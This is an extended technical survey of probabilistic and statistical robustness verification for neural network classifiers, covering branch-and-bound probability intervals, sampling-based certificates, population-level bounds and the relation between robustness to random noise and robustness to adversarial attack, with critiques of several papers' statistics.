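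Partitioning requires many more boxes as the number of inputs grows. With d inputs, the failure boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1 (a line when d = 2). Halving every side of the undecided boxes halves the width of the interval but multiplies the number of boxes on the boundary by about 2ᵈ⁻¹. Making the interval ten times narrower therefore takes about 10 times as many boxes with two inputs and about 10,000 times as many with five. For an MNIST image, cutting every pixel's range in half just once would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. Cutting only the inputs that matter can greatly reduce this number, but it doesn't help when hundreds of pixels each matter a little.

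### Branch and bound for probabilities

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, automate this process with the bound propagation that ordinary verifiers use:

1. Start with a single box that covers the whole input space, and with 0 and 1 as the limits on p.
2. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
3. Bound the margin on each of them.
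4. If every input in a box fails, add its probability to the lower limit. If every input is safe, subtract its probability from the upper limit.
5. Cut each box that is still undecided in two, and return to step 2.

The interval is valid no matter when the tester stops. Boetius and colleagues prove that it shrinks towards p if margins of exactly zero have probability zero and the program keeps splitting the input space along every dimension.

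The choice of cut strongly affects how tight the bounds are. On the example network at radius 2, five cuts that each halve the longest side can leave p between 0 and 1/4. Boetius and colleagues instead use a quick calculation to predict which cut will improve the bounds most. On the example, their rule cuts x₁ three times before cutting x₂, and five cuts put p between 1/16 and 3/16. Their convergence proof covers a version of this rule that also halves the longest side at regular intervals, but not the rule alone. The modified version performed about as well.

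They tested the method on three of the five-input ACAS Xu networks and measured how often each violates a safety property under uniformly distributed inputs. The exact values come from another program, ProVe_SLR, which ran on more powerful hardware.

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
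| N₄,₉ | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

These runs used a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Still, the certain interval for the first network took an hour, while 10,000 random draws would give a 99% confidence interval about as narrow with very little computation, because the network is so small. I think the certain interval is worth computing mainly when any chance of error is unacceptable or when p is so small that sampling is also slow.

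When only two of the five inputs varied, by up to 5% of their range, the method took an average of 21 seconds per problem. An earlier program, SpaceScanner, reportedly took an average of 33 minutes on similar problems, even though it ran on better hardware.

To find the method's limits, Boetius and colleagues built a series of income-prediction problems with one to eight inputs. Each problem was to check whether a network met a fairness requirement, which set a minimum ratio between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable prediction. For a network with ten hidden units, the method solved the problem with seven inputs in under 30 minutes but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. Network size had little effect. With four inputs, the method handled networks of up to 10,000 units, although the larger networks may not have had more complicated decision boundaries.

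The program must also be able to compute the probability of any box. This is easy for independent noise, and a tester can handle correlated Gaussian noise by adding a linear layer that turns independent inputs into correlated ones. The published method does not account for rounding errors in these calculations, so its intervals are guaranteed only in exact arithmetic.

### Probabilistic hulls

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use random samples to decide where to cut the input space. The resulting pieces, called hulls, are boxes aligned with the Gaussian distribution of the inputs, which makes their probabilities easy to compute. The method draws samples from the undecided hull with the highest probability, keeps mostly those whose outputs lie near the failure boundary, and fits a regression tree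 to them. The tree splits the hull with a series of cuts, each on a single input, and the final pieces become the new hulls. The verifier CROWN then tries to prove each new hull safe or failing.

The samples affect only where the method cuts the input space. A poor sample makes the method slower or its interval wider, but the interval is still valid.

The table compares this method with ProbStar, which tracks sets of inputs and their probabilities through a ReLU network, and with a basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side. All times are for parallel runs.

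| Networks | Inputs | Method | Interval width, percentage points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, nine networks | 5 | Hulls | 1.5 to 7.6 | 47 to 386 s |
| | | ProbStar | 4.6 to 12.0 | 145 to 747 s |
| ACAS Xu copies with tanh units, nine networks | 5 | Hulls | 1.4 to 7.8 | 60 to 1,339 s |
| | | Basic branch and bound | 1.6 to 23.2 | 1,020 s to the 1,800 s limit |
| Rocket lander, four problems | 9 | Hulls | 7.9 to 65.2 | 13 to 34 s |
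| | | ProbStar | 35.7 to 83.2 | 117 to 225 s |

The rocket networks have only five layers of 20 units, so the wide intervals show how much harder it is to handle nine inputs than five. The widths also depend on when the programs stop. In the rocket tests, the programs ignored regions with a probability below 0.1%, but the combined probability of many such regions can be significant.

Hulls clearly beat ProbStar on these problems, but the evidence that they beat branch and bound is weaker. Li and colleagues attribute the basic version of branch and bound to Boetius and colleagues, whose experiments used the better cutting rule. On the original ACAS Xu networks, the basic version timed out after two hours and the table gives no interval for it, although branch and bound has a valid interval at every point in its run. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on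 one of the nine ACAS Xu networks, and that network then had the narrowest interval of the nine. Their results also can't be compared directly with those of Boetius and colleagues, because the input distributions and hardware differ.

Intervals of this kind are certain to contain the failure rate, so a tester can combine them by taking their overlap. For ACAS Xu network 1-6, the hulls gave an interval of 0% to 1.5%, and ProbStar gave 0.3% to 6.6%. If both programs are correct, the failure rate is between 0.3% and 1.5%.

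### Inputs with an imprecisely known distribution

All these intervals assume the tester knows the input distribution exactly. A probability box, or p-box, drops that assumption. For every value v, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the input is at most v, and it allows any distribution within those limits.

Suppose x₂ in the example network is fixed at 0, so that the network fails when x₁ is at least 1.5. The tester knows that the noise in x₁ is roughly uniform with a radius between 1.5 and 2. The probability that x₁ is below 1.5 is then between 87.5% and 100%, so p is between 0% and 12.5%. The whole width of this interval comes from the tester's ignorance of the noise, so the tester can narrow it by measuring the noise better but not by computing more.

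On a larger network, the computation itself widens the bounds somewhat. An earlier method propagates p-boxes through ReLU networks as sets and gives guaranteed bounds, but these can be much too wide. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) instead propagates samples chosen to cover the p-box, and proves error bounds that depend on how dense the covering is. It demonstrates the method on ACAS Xu, both as a standalone verifier and as a partial check on how much of the older method's width is unnecessary. A dense covering is likely to need many more samples as the number of uncertain inputs grows.

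### Sampling only where proof fails

Mangal and colleagues proposed combining proof with sampling to check their robustness property, which limits how steeply the network's output may change between two random inputs. Abstract interpretation first follows whole sets of inputs through the network at once to find a region that contains every violation. Importance sampling then concentrates the draws in that region and corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

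The same idea works for an ordinary violation probability. In the example network at radius 2, a verifier can prove that every failure has x₁ ≥ 7/6, a region with probability 5/24. On average, 3/5 of the draws from that region fail, and multiplying by the region's probability gives the correct violation probability, 5/24 × 3/5 = 1/8. Sampling only that region takes about a tenth as many draws as sampling the whole square for the same accuracy.

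The saving is much larger for rare failures. If the proof shows that all failures lie in a region with probability one in a million, then 4,603 draws from that region without a failure show, with 99% confidence, that p is at most one in a billion. Plain sampling would need 4.6 billion draws for the same bound.

The first stage of this method proves that no failures lie outside the region, so the only uncertainty is the ordinary sampling error of the estimate inside it. The main weakness is that the region may cover almost the whole input space. This is likely for large networks, especially since a property of pairs doubles the number of inputs that the proof must handle. Anderson and Sojoudi also point out that the method only works on networks built from conditional linear pieces, such as ReLU networks.

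Anderson and Sojoudi suggest a different combination for deep networks, replacing the later layers with linear bounds and sampling the resulting shallow network. The shallow network's safety value is never higher than the original's, so a certificate for it applies to the deep network with the same confidence, although the bound on the margin is looser. In tests on networks with up to 25 layers, the shallowest versions reduced sampling time by nearly a factor of 100.

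### Tightening a verifier with samples

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use sampling inside the verifier. To replace a ReLU with straight lines, a verifier needs the range of the ReLU's inputs. Bounds guaranteed to contain this range tend to be too wide, and the errors accumulate from layer to layer. In a toy network whose true output range is −33 to 18.9, simple interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32, and CROWN gives −42 to 24.3.

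PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, runs random inputs through the network and uses the smallest and largest values observed at each unit as that unit's range. The rest of the verifier works as before. They report certified radii up to 3.31 times those of earlier probabilistic methods and up to 3.62 times those of worst-case verifiers, with at least 99% confidence.

The guarantee is weaker here than in the method of Mangal and colleagues. A result of "robust" no longer proves that every input within the radius is safe. An observed range is never wider than the true one, so every error makes the network look safer. Suppose a unit is active on only one input in a million. A sample of 4,603 draws will miss those inputs 99.5% of the time, and the verifier will then treat the unit as permanently inactive and miss any failure that the unit causes.

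For a single unit, Marzari and colleagues calculate that ln α / ln(1 − η) draws are enough for the observed range to include a fraction 1 − η of future values with confidence 1 − α. This formula is correct for one end of the range, but covering both ends takes more draws. At η = 0.1% and 99% confidence, the formula gives 4,603 draws, which provide only about 94% confidence for both ends together. Reaching 99% takes 6,636 draws.

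Extending the claim to a whole network requires far more random draws. For 1,000 hidden units, the formula requires about 11.5 million separate draws for each unit to reach the same coverage and confidence. A tester who only wants to know that 99.9% of inputs within the radius are safe can get the same assurance by running the network on 4,603 random inputs and observing no failures.

Because coverage alone does not measure how badly the remaining inputs might violate the bounds, Marzari and colleagues add limits on the size of the error, based on extreme value theory, which CLEVER also uses. The case for PT-LiRPA over plain sampling depends on these limits. Results from extreme value theory generally depend on how values behave near their extremes, where a random sample has the fewest points. A tester can reasonably use PT-LiRPA when an exact verifier runs out of time, but should report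 its answer separately from proofs.

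## From single inputs to a statement about the whole model

A tester who wants to make a claim about a whole network sees only some of the perturbations around each input and only some of the inputs the network will receive. Both gaps create uncertainty, and sampling more perturbations around the same inputs provides no information about other inputs.

### Two summaries that can disagree

A tester can average the violation probability p(x) over the population of inputs x, or report the share of inputs for which p(x) is within a tolerance. These summaries can rank two models differently. In an invented example, every input to model A fails on 0.2% of perturbations, while 95% of inputs to model B never fail and the other 5% fail on 20%. Model A has the lower average, 0.2% against 1%, but with a tolerance of 0.1%, model B has 95% of inputs within tolerance and model A has none.

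| Model | Mean failure rate | Share of inputs within 0.1% | Share of inputs within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 95% | 95% |

Model A makes fewer errors overall, but none of its inputs meets a tolerance of 0.1%. The mean is better for a user who cares about the total number of errors. The share is more useful when repeated failure on one input is a problem in itself, for example if the network keeps misclassifying the same patient's scan.

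Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue for using the mean when perturbations are random. They imagine a medical classifier that cannot be fooled by any perturbation on 80% of scans but is often fooled by random noise on the rest. They would prefer a network that is right on 95% of random perturbations across all scans, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans.

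The mean is also much easier to estimate. Wang and colleagues found that one random perturbation per input is often enough, because a few fragile inputs usually account for most of the mean. If the inputs are independent, each single-perturbation test fails with probability equal to the mean, so the exact binomial interval applies. For model B, 1,000 inputs with one perturbation each give a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. Unlimited perturbations of the same inputs would reduce it only to 0.14 points, because the choice of inputs also adds error. Estimating the share within a small tolerance takes thousands of perturbations per input.

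### A two-level inference

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently from the population, runs the zero-failure test on each with a tolerance of 0.1% and 4,603 perturbations, and finds that 950 pass. An input whose failure rate exceeds the tolerance passes with probability at most 0.01.

1. Let θ be the probability that a randomly drawn input passes. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of θ at which 950 or more passes would have probability 5%. It is 93.7%.
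2. Let s be the share of inputs within the tolerance. Even if all of them pass, false passes add at most 0.01 × (1 − s), so θ ≤ s + 0.01(1 − s).
3. Rearranging gives s ≥ (θ − 0.01)/0.99, which is 93.6%.

The combined guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, at least 93.6% of inputs in the population have a violation probability of at most 0.1% under the chosen noise.

The tester doesn't have to add the 1% to the 5%, because false passes are already part of the pass rate θ. But the tester can't tell from the guarantee which inputs are robust. To claim with 99% confidence that no input passed wrongly, the tester would have to divide the 1% among all 1,000 tests, which raises the number of perturbations per input to 11,508.

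The bound can also be far below the true share, because the zero-failure test often rejects robust inputs. If every input had a violation probability of 0.05%, all of them would meet the tolerance, but only about 10% would pass the test.

*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to extend certificates for single examples to a population. If each certificate guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − φ, and s of m examples receive one, the overall success rate is at least

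(1 − φ) · max( 0, s/m − √(ln(2/ψ)/(2m)) )

with probability at least 1 − ψ. For 950 certificates out of 1,000 and ψ = 5%, the second factor is 90.7%, three points below the exact bound. The formula has no term for false passes, so a tester whose certificates come from sampling must correct for them separately.

### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim define tower robustness as the probability that the network correctly labels a random neighbour of a random input, which equals one minus the mean failure rate. The name comes from the tower law, under which averaging within each neighbourhood and then across neighbourhoods gives the overall average. Model A's tower robustness is 99.8% and model B's is 99%.

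The robustness measure is meant not to depend on a tolerance, but the method for bounding it uses one, η. The method applies an exact binomial test to each image to check whether its failure rate is at most η. With η and the test's error probability both set to 10%, the paper's formula implies that the test takes about 177 perturbations for an image with a 5% failure rate and about 5,600 for one with a 9% failure rate.

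If a share s of inputs is within the tolerance, then

(1 − η)·s ≤ tower robustness ≤ 1 − η·(1 − s).

The lower limit applies if the non-robust inputs always fail, and the upper limit applies if their failure probability barely exceeds the tolerance. With s = 95% and η = 0.1%, tower robustness could be anywhere from 94.9% to 99.995%, so the share of robust inputs only loosely constrains the mean.

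Mu and Lim then correct for errors in the single-image tests, but because of a sign error they divide by 1 + α instead of 1 − α. Their lower bound on the share of robust inputs is still valid but weaker than necessary. In the example with a pass rate of 93.7%, the bound is 91.8% instead of 93.6%.

Another slip could lead to false certificates. They compare the exact test with the Agresti–Coull interval on an image with two failures in 30 draws and a tolerance of 1%. The interval's lower limit is 1.5%, which is evidence that the failure rate is above the tolerance, but they read it as evidence of the opposite. A tester who programmed the rule as printed would certify the images that fail most often. The correct rule is to certify an image only if the upper limit is below the tolerance.

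The experiments cover six training methods on all 10,000 test images in each dataset, with an L∞ radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a method that trains on the worst random perturbations had the highest lower bound, over 90.6%, and PGD adversarial training was second, at slightly above 80%. These figures must come from stricter settings than the default of 10% for both η and α, because at the default the printed formula can't exceed 74% even if every image passes. Mu and Lim treat the pass rate on the test images as the pass rate for the whole population. With 10,000 images, accounting for sampling error would lower the pass rate by less than one percentage point.

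A tester who only wants tower robustness can estimate it directly. If the tester makes one noisy copy of each of 10,000 images and the network labels 9,200 of the copies correctly, the exact 95% lower bound on tower robustness is about 91.5%. This method needs no tolerance and only one run of the network per image. The indirect bounds are useful when the tester already has certificates for individual images, because images that a verifier has proved robust can count as always correct while sampling covers the rest.

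### Probably approximately global certification

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, bound the distance to the nearest failure instead of a failure rate. They focus on inputs that the network classifies confidently, since no useful classifier can keep the same label around every possible input. Their guarantee has the form

P( oracle distance < r given that confidence ≥ c ) < η.

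The oracle is any program that returns a distance from an input to the nearest point with a different label. Confidence is the network's softmax score for its chosen label, a number between 0 and 1.

The method reduces each sampled input to two numbers, its oracle distance and its confidence. For a radius r and a confidence threshold c, a counterexample is an input with a distance below r and a confidence of at least c. On a plot of the two numbers, counterexamples fall in a region with a single corner at (r, c). With high probability, a large enough sample contains a point from every such region whose probability is at least u. In that case, any region without a sampled point has a probability below u. If at least a share w of inputs reach the confidence threshold, the probability that one of these inputs is a counterexample is then below u/w. The tester sets u = ηw to make this bound equal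 to η.

The required number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ 2/(u ln 2) · ( ln(2/α) + 2 ln(2n) − ln(1 − e^(−nu/8)) ).

With η, w and α all at 1%, this gives 989,534 samples. This count doesn't depend on the number of inputs to the network, because the argument uses only the two numbers for each sample. The oracle's running time still depends on the network. If the tester made one choice of r and c in advance, the zero-failure formula would give only about 53,000 samples. The extra samples let the tester choose r and c after seeing the results.

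Blohm and colleagues use the sample to build a curve showing, for each confidence level, the smallest oracle distance observed at that level or above. They tested it on 40 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, half of them adversarially trained, with 39,000 to 9.5 million parameters. One oracle was PGD with many small steps, which returns the distance to the first failure it finds. The other was auto_LiRPA, a bound-propagation program, combined with a binary search over radii. Because auto_LiRPA is slower, they relaxed η and w to 5% for it and used 31,635 samples. Average running times ranged from 12 seconds for a small MNIST network to about five hours for the largest CIFAR-10 network.

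In 211 of 230 runs, the results on 10,000 unseen test images were consistent with the guarantee. In the worst run, 1.7% of sufficiently confident images fell below the curve, when the guaranteed limit was 1%. At 99% confidence, two or three runs would be expected to fail, not 19, although the choice of test images also adds some random error. Blohm and colleagues suggest that unrepresentative validation data may explain many of the failures. Five of the six failures for one type of network came from a single split of the data.

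### What the guarantee leaves out

Blohm and colleagues never check whether labels are correct, so a tester needs to report accuracy alongside the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers all inputs above a confidence threshold taken together. It doesn't give a reliable minimum distance for each input, although the paper describes it as a high-probability bound for any point. A rare group of inputs could be fragile even at high confidence, as long as it makes up less than 1% of the confident inputs. There is no conditional guarantee above the highest confidence levels that the sample covers well.

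The meaning of "distance" depends on the oracle. A curve based on auto_LiRPA gives a lower bound on the true distances, possibly a loose one. A curve based on PGD bounds only how often PGD will succeed at a smaller distance, and a better attack may succeed much closer to the input. The check on test images can't reveal this weakness, because the check uses the same oracle.

The sampling in the experiments is a bigger problem. The theorem requires independent draws from the population, but Blohm and colleagues drew images repeatedly from a validation set and added Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10, that set has 10,000 images, so each appears about 99 times. A kind of image that makes up one in 10,000 of the population has a 37% chance of being absent from the validation set, and noisy copies of other images won't replace it.

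They provide a theorem for samples from a slightly wrong distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The limit then rises from η to

(ηw + Λ)/(w − Λ).

When η and w are both 1%, a distance of 0.1% raises the limit to about 12%, and a distance of 0.5% raises it above 100%. A program could easily distinguish clean photographs from noisy ones, so the distance in these experiments is probably close to 1. The agreement on test images is decent evidence that the curves are useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they hold for ordinary photographs.

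### Cumulative robustness curves

A curve can show the share of robust inputs at every tolerance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, define

R(t) = the share of inputs with p(x) ≤ t.

In the invented example, model A's curve is at 0% for tolerances below 0.2% and at 100% from 0.2% upward. Model B's curve stays at 95% until the tolerance reaches 20%. The curves cross at 0.2%, so the ranking depends on the tolerance. The area above each curve, plotted on a linear scale from 0 to 1, equals the mean failure rate, so the curve contains both summaries.

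Li and colleagues avoid the shortage of test images by drawing inputs from a program that generates handwritten characters in 50 classes. It can supply as many independent inputs as the tester needs, but the result then applies to the program's characters and not necessarily to people's handwriting. They were also interested in tolerances as low as 10⁻¹⁵, where plain sampling is useless and splitting every input takes too long. Their algorithm, ACE, combines splitting with curve-fitting:

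1. Draw N inputs from the program and 200 perturbations of each.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the margins around each input, and use a normal curve to predict its failure rate.
3. Run multilevel splitting on a small subset of the inputs.
4. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of the predicted rate to the logarithm of the rate from splitting.
5. Use the line to correct the predictions for the other inputs, and build R(t) from all N.

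The table gives results for a character classifier, averaged over 30 runs of about two hours each, with standard deviations in brackets. Here p(x) counts changes from the network's own label.

| Method | Inputs | R(10⁻⁵) | R(10⁻¹⁰) | R(10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 96.7% (4.5) | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting on every input | 70 | 94.9% (2.7) | 87.6% (3.5) | 76.4% (4.7) |
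| ACE, splitting on 60 inputs | 800 | 95.0% (0.4) | 86.4% (0.9) | 73.5% (2.8) |

ACE's estimates vary less between runs, and Li and colleagues conclude that they are more accurate. That would follow if all the methods were unbiased, as the paper states, but a straight line fitted to 60 inputs can be wrong in the same direction every time. At 10⁻¹⁵, ACE's average is 2.9 points below splitting's, about three times the standard error of the difference, so a small bias seems likely. Splitting is also an imperfect reference, because Li and colleagues used ten moves per level. Webb and colleagues needed about 250 for acceptable accuracy on MNIST, so some of the failure rates from splitting may be too low.

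The paper starts from a framework in which Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. For 800 inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 4.8 percentage points, but it assumes the tester knows for certain whether each input meets the tolerance. The regression has no error bound, so the finished curve is an estimate.

### Test inputs unlike those in use

All these methods describe the population from which the tester sampled the inputs. If 10% of the inputs in use come from a kind of camera that the tester never sampled, the guarantee of 93.6% becomes at best 84.3% for the mixture. The inputs must also be independent. A thousand frames from 20 videos contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs.

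*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) shows how easily a sample can become unrepresentative. The tool runs RoMA on 100 images from each class and averages the scores. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, airplanes scored highest at 99.91%, while cats and ships scored lowest at 99.52%. But all the airplane images showed the Airbus A320-200, which also appears in the training data, so the score applies only to pictures of that aircraft, and other airplanes might score lower. Levy and colleagues chose it to test the tool's use in aerospace, and they acknowledge that the method needs representative samples.

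Their error calculation is also too optimistic. They report that the chance of an error above five percentage points is less than 0.16% for every class. They get this figure by applying Hoeffding's inequality as if every score lay within five sample standard deviations of the mean. A few very fragile images missing from the sample would break that assumption. If scores can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the inequality shows only that an average of 100 images has at most a 61% chance of being more than five points too high. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 600 images per class. Levy and Perl nevertheless recommend gRoMA to regulators as a source of formal error bounds.

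Measuring on training images also samples the wrong population. Wang and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under attack was 97% on training images and 47% on test images. They found that the mean failure rate under random noise generalizes much better to new images, but a tester should still use images the network was not trained on.

### Picking the best of many models

A developer who tests 20 networks and reports only the best will tend to choose one that was lucky with its test inputs. The developer can correct for this by dividing the error probability by 20. For 950 passes out of 1,000, that lowers the guaranteed share of robust inputs only from 93.6% to about 92.7%. Alternatively, the developer can choose a network using one set of inputs and measure its robustness on another.

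Retraining adds more variation. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in their random seed. They used α,β-CROWN to count how many of 100 images each network provably classified the same way under every perturbation within a given radius. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at an L∞ radius of 0.007, the share of certified images averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Eleven papers on certified robustness that they surveyed reported improvements of at most 2 to 10 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

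A robustness guarantee for one finished network holds despite this variation, but a retrained copy needs its own test. To show that one training method beats another, researchers need to train networks with several random seeds for each method.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half and checked whether the same seeds did well on both halves. Correlations between the halves were at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on photographs used to identify frost on Mars. They conclude that robustness may not carry over to new data, and that larger test sets are unlikely to solve the problem. But the standard deviation for the Mars networks was only about 5 to 6 points at five of the six radii. Deciding each of 100 images by a coin toss would give a standard deviation of 5 points, so much of that variation may reflect the small test set.

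### Averages that hide a fragile class

Suppose the 1,000 inputs in the example are split evenly among ten classes. A total of 950 passes could mean that 95 inputs pass in every class, or that all 100 pass in nine classes and only 50 pass in the tenth.

Large gaps between classes are common, at least under attack. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a finding by Benz and colleagues that accuracy under attack can differ by more than 30 percentage points between classes. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cats and deer as the most vulnerable classes. Its training method made them considerably more robust but slightly reduced accuracy under attack for some of the stronger classes. A developer who looks only at the average may make these gaps worse. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes earlier evidence that ordinary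 adversarial training can raise average robustness while creating severe disparities between groups.

A tester should therefore report each class separately, but this takes more inputs. If 95 of 100 inputs in a class pass, the 95% lower bound on that class's pass rate is 89.8%. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs an error probability of 0.5%, which lowers the bound to about 86.5%. gRoMA's ranking of classes is also uncertain, because the gap between airplanes and cats is 0.39 points and the stated error margin is five points. A class can also contain a fragile group, such as photographs taken at night, so the tester should choose the groups that matter before seeing the results and sample enough inputs from each.

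## What a low failure rate says about an attacker

A low violation probability p limits an attacker only in special cases, because an attacker chooses a perturbation instead of drawing one at random. If p is 10⁻⁹ and the attacker can only submit random draws from the tester's input model, the chance that any of a million attempts succeeds is about 0.1%. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who can compute the network's gradients or learn from its outputs on earlier attempts.

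### The same networks under noise and under attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 229 image classifiers against both random noise and attacks. The classifiers cover seven datasets, ten network designs and 13 training methods, and each noise test used 100 random perturbations per image.

The table gives some of their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from an L∞ box. Both noise training and adversarial training used perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03.

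| Training | Accuracy without noise | Still correct, noise radius 0.03 | Still correct, noise radius 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

After ordinary training, the network keeps 97.64% of its correct predictions under noise of radius 0.03, yet AutoAttack fools it on every image. Training on noise makes the network more robust to noise but doesn't help against AutoAttack.

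Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also produces probabilistic robustness, but that training for probabilistic robustness does not produce adversarial robustness. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate training methods for random noise. There is strong evidence that training on noise gives almost no protection against attacks. Whether adversarial training also gives robustness to noise depends on which images the tester counts.

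### Counting the images that the network already gets wrong

The noise figures measure how often noise makes the network fail on images that it classifies correctly without noise, while the attack figures count all images. Multiplying a noise figure by the network's accuracy without noise makes the two comparable, since both are then relative to all test images.

| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
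|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| On uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD adversarial training | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

At radius 0.03, PGD training does nine percentage points worse than ordinary training. It overtakes ordinary training somewhere between 0.03 and 0.08, and is 35 points ahead at 0.12. So adversarial training gives robustness to noise several times larger than the perturbations used in training. But a user who expects only small noise and no attacker does better with ordinary training, which also took 3 seconds per pass through the data instead of 30.

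Training on Gaussian noise is a good alternative for that user. It matches PGD training at radius 0.12, beats it at the smaller radii and keeps 93.3% accuracy without noise. When the test noise is also Gaussian, its product at radius 0.12 is only 65.8%, against 76.7% for PGD training. In these tests, Gaussian noise was more harmful than uniform noise of the same radius, probably because many draws landed on the edge of the box.

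KL-PGD, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced, uses attacks designed to change the network's output probabilities as much as possible, instead of maximising the loss on the correct label. It kept 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and did better under noise than PGD training at all three radii. It is therefore fair to say that someone who needs protection from attackers anyway gets the noise robustness "for free".

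The products slightly understate accuracy under noise, because noise sometimes corrects a mistake. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, 2022) measured that accuracy directly on all CIFAR-10 test images, using their own networks and uniform noise of radius 8/255. Accuracy was 91.3% after ordinary training and 84.2% after PGD training, so ordinary training is also more accurate at this radius when measured directly.

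The benchmark leaves out misclassified images on the grounds that a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer under noise is not robust in any useful sense. That is a good objection to a score that rewards consistency, but the benchmark's score compares the network's answer with the correct label, so a network that is consistently wrong about an image would get no credit for it. One of the papers quoted in support says that the robustness of a misclassified image "should be 0", which is a reason to count such images as failures rather than leave them out.

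Leaving out the images a network already misclassifies also means comparing networks on different images. The ordinary network is tested on about 1,100 more images than the PGD-trained one, and those are probably harder than average. The benchmark's figures for the gap between training and test images seem to count every image, because the gap for PGD training is 11.4 points at radius 0.03, and adding that to the test figure of 99.63% would give more than 100%.

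Multiplying by accuracy also reverses the ranking at a fixed tolerance. At radius 0.03, the published share of images with a failure rate of at most 1% is 89.8% for ordinary training and 98.0% for PGD training. Multiplied by accuracy, the shares are 85.2% and 82.2%. These figures are rough because an image passes if at most one of its 100 draws fails, so an image with a true failure rate of 2%, twice the tolerance, passes 40% of the time.

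### Why random draws miss what an attack finds

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared the sizes of successful attacks and harmless noise. For CIFAR-10, they trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of classes. They attacked every image with a gradient method and recorded the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that worked. They then drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was several times that length.

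In the median pair of classes, the attack succeeded on 90% of test images. The table shows the share of those images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations also succeeded.

| Radius of the ball, relative to the attack | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| 5 times | 2.57% | 13.35% |
| 10 times | 40.57% | 57.43% |

On ImageNet, noise from a ball ten times the size of the attack succeeded on only 2.5% of the susceptible images for a ResNet50 and 1.4% for a VGG19.

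The simplest explanation assumes that the boundary between two labels is flat near the image, at distance s. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation only slightly longer than s. A random perturbation crosses only if it moves at least s in that direction. In d dimensions, a random perturbation of length L typically moves only about L/√d in any given direction, because its length is spread over all of them. This is the geometric form of the cancellation that lets *PROVEN* certify larger radii for random noise.

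A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so √d is about 55. Noise from a ball of radius 5s therefore typically moves the image toward or away from the boundary by less than a tenth of the distance to it. Crossing the boundary takes a movement of about 11 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁸. With only two inputs, the same noise would cross the boundary 37% of the time. Sutton and colleagues prove that this probability falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

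The flat-boundary model explains why noise exposes so few failures, but it underestimates how many. For a ball of radius 10s, the same calculation predicts that 2,000 draws would expose failures in about 0.003% of CIFAR-10 images, but the experiment exposed them in 41%. One possible reason is that the attack missed the nearest failure. If the true distance were 40% smaller, the model would predict failures in roughly half of the images, and Carlini and colleagues found errors of that size in many of their exact comparisons. Noise this large may also reach failures in other directions, or make the picture hard to recognise.

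Better sampling methods can't solve this problem. Multilevel splitting could in principle correctly estimate a violation probability of 10⁻²⁸, but an attacker would still need only one gradient calculation and a short step to find a violation.

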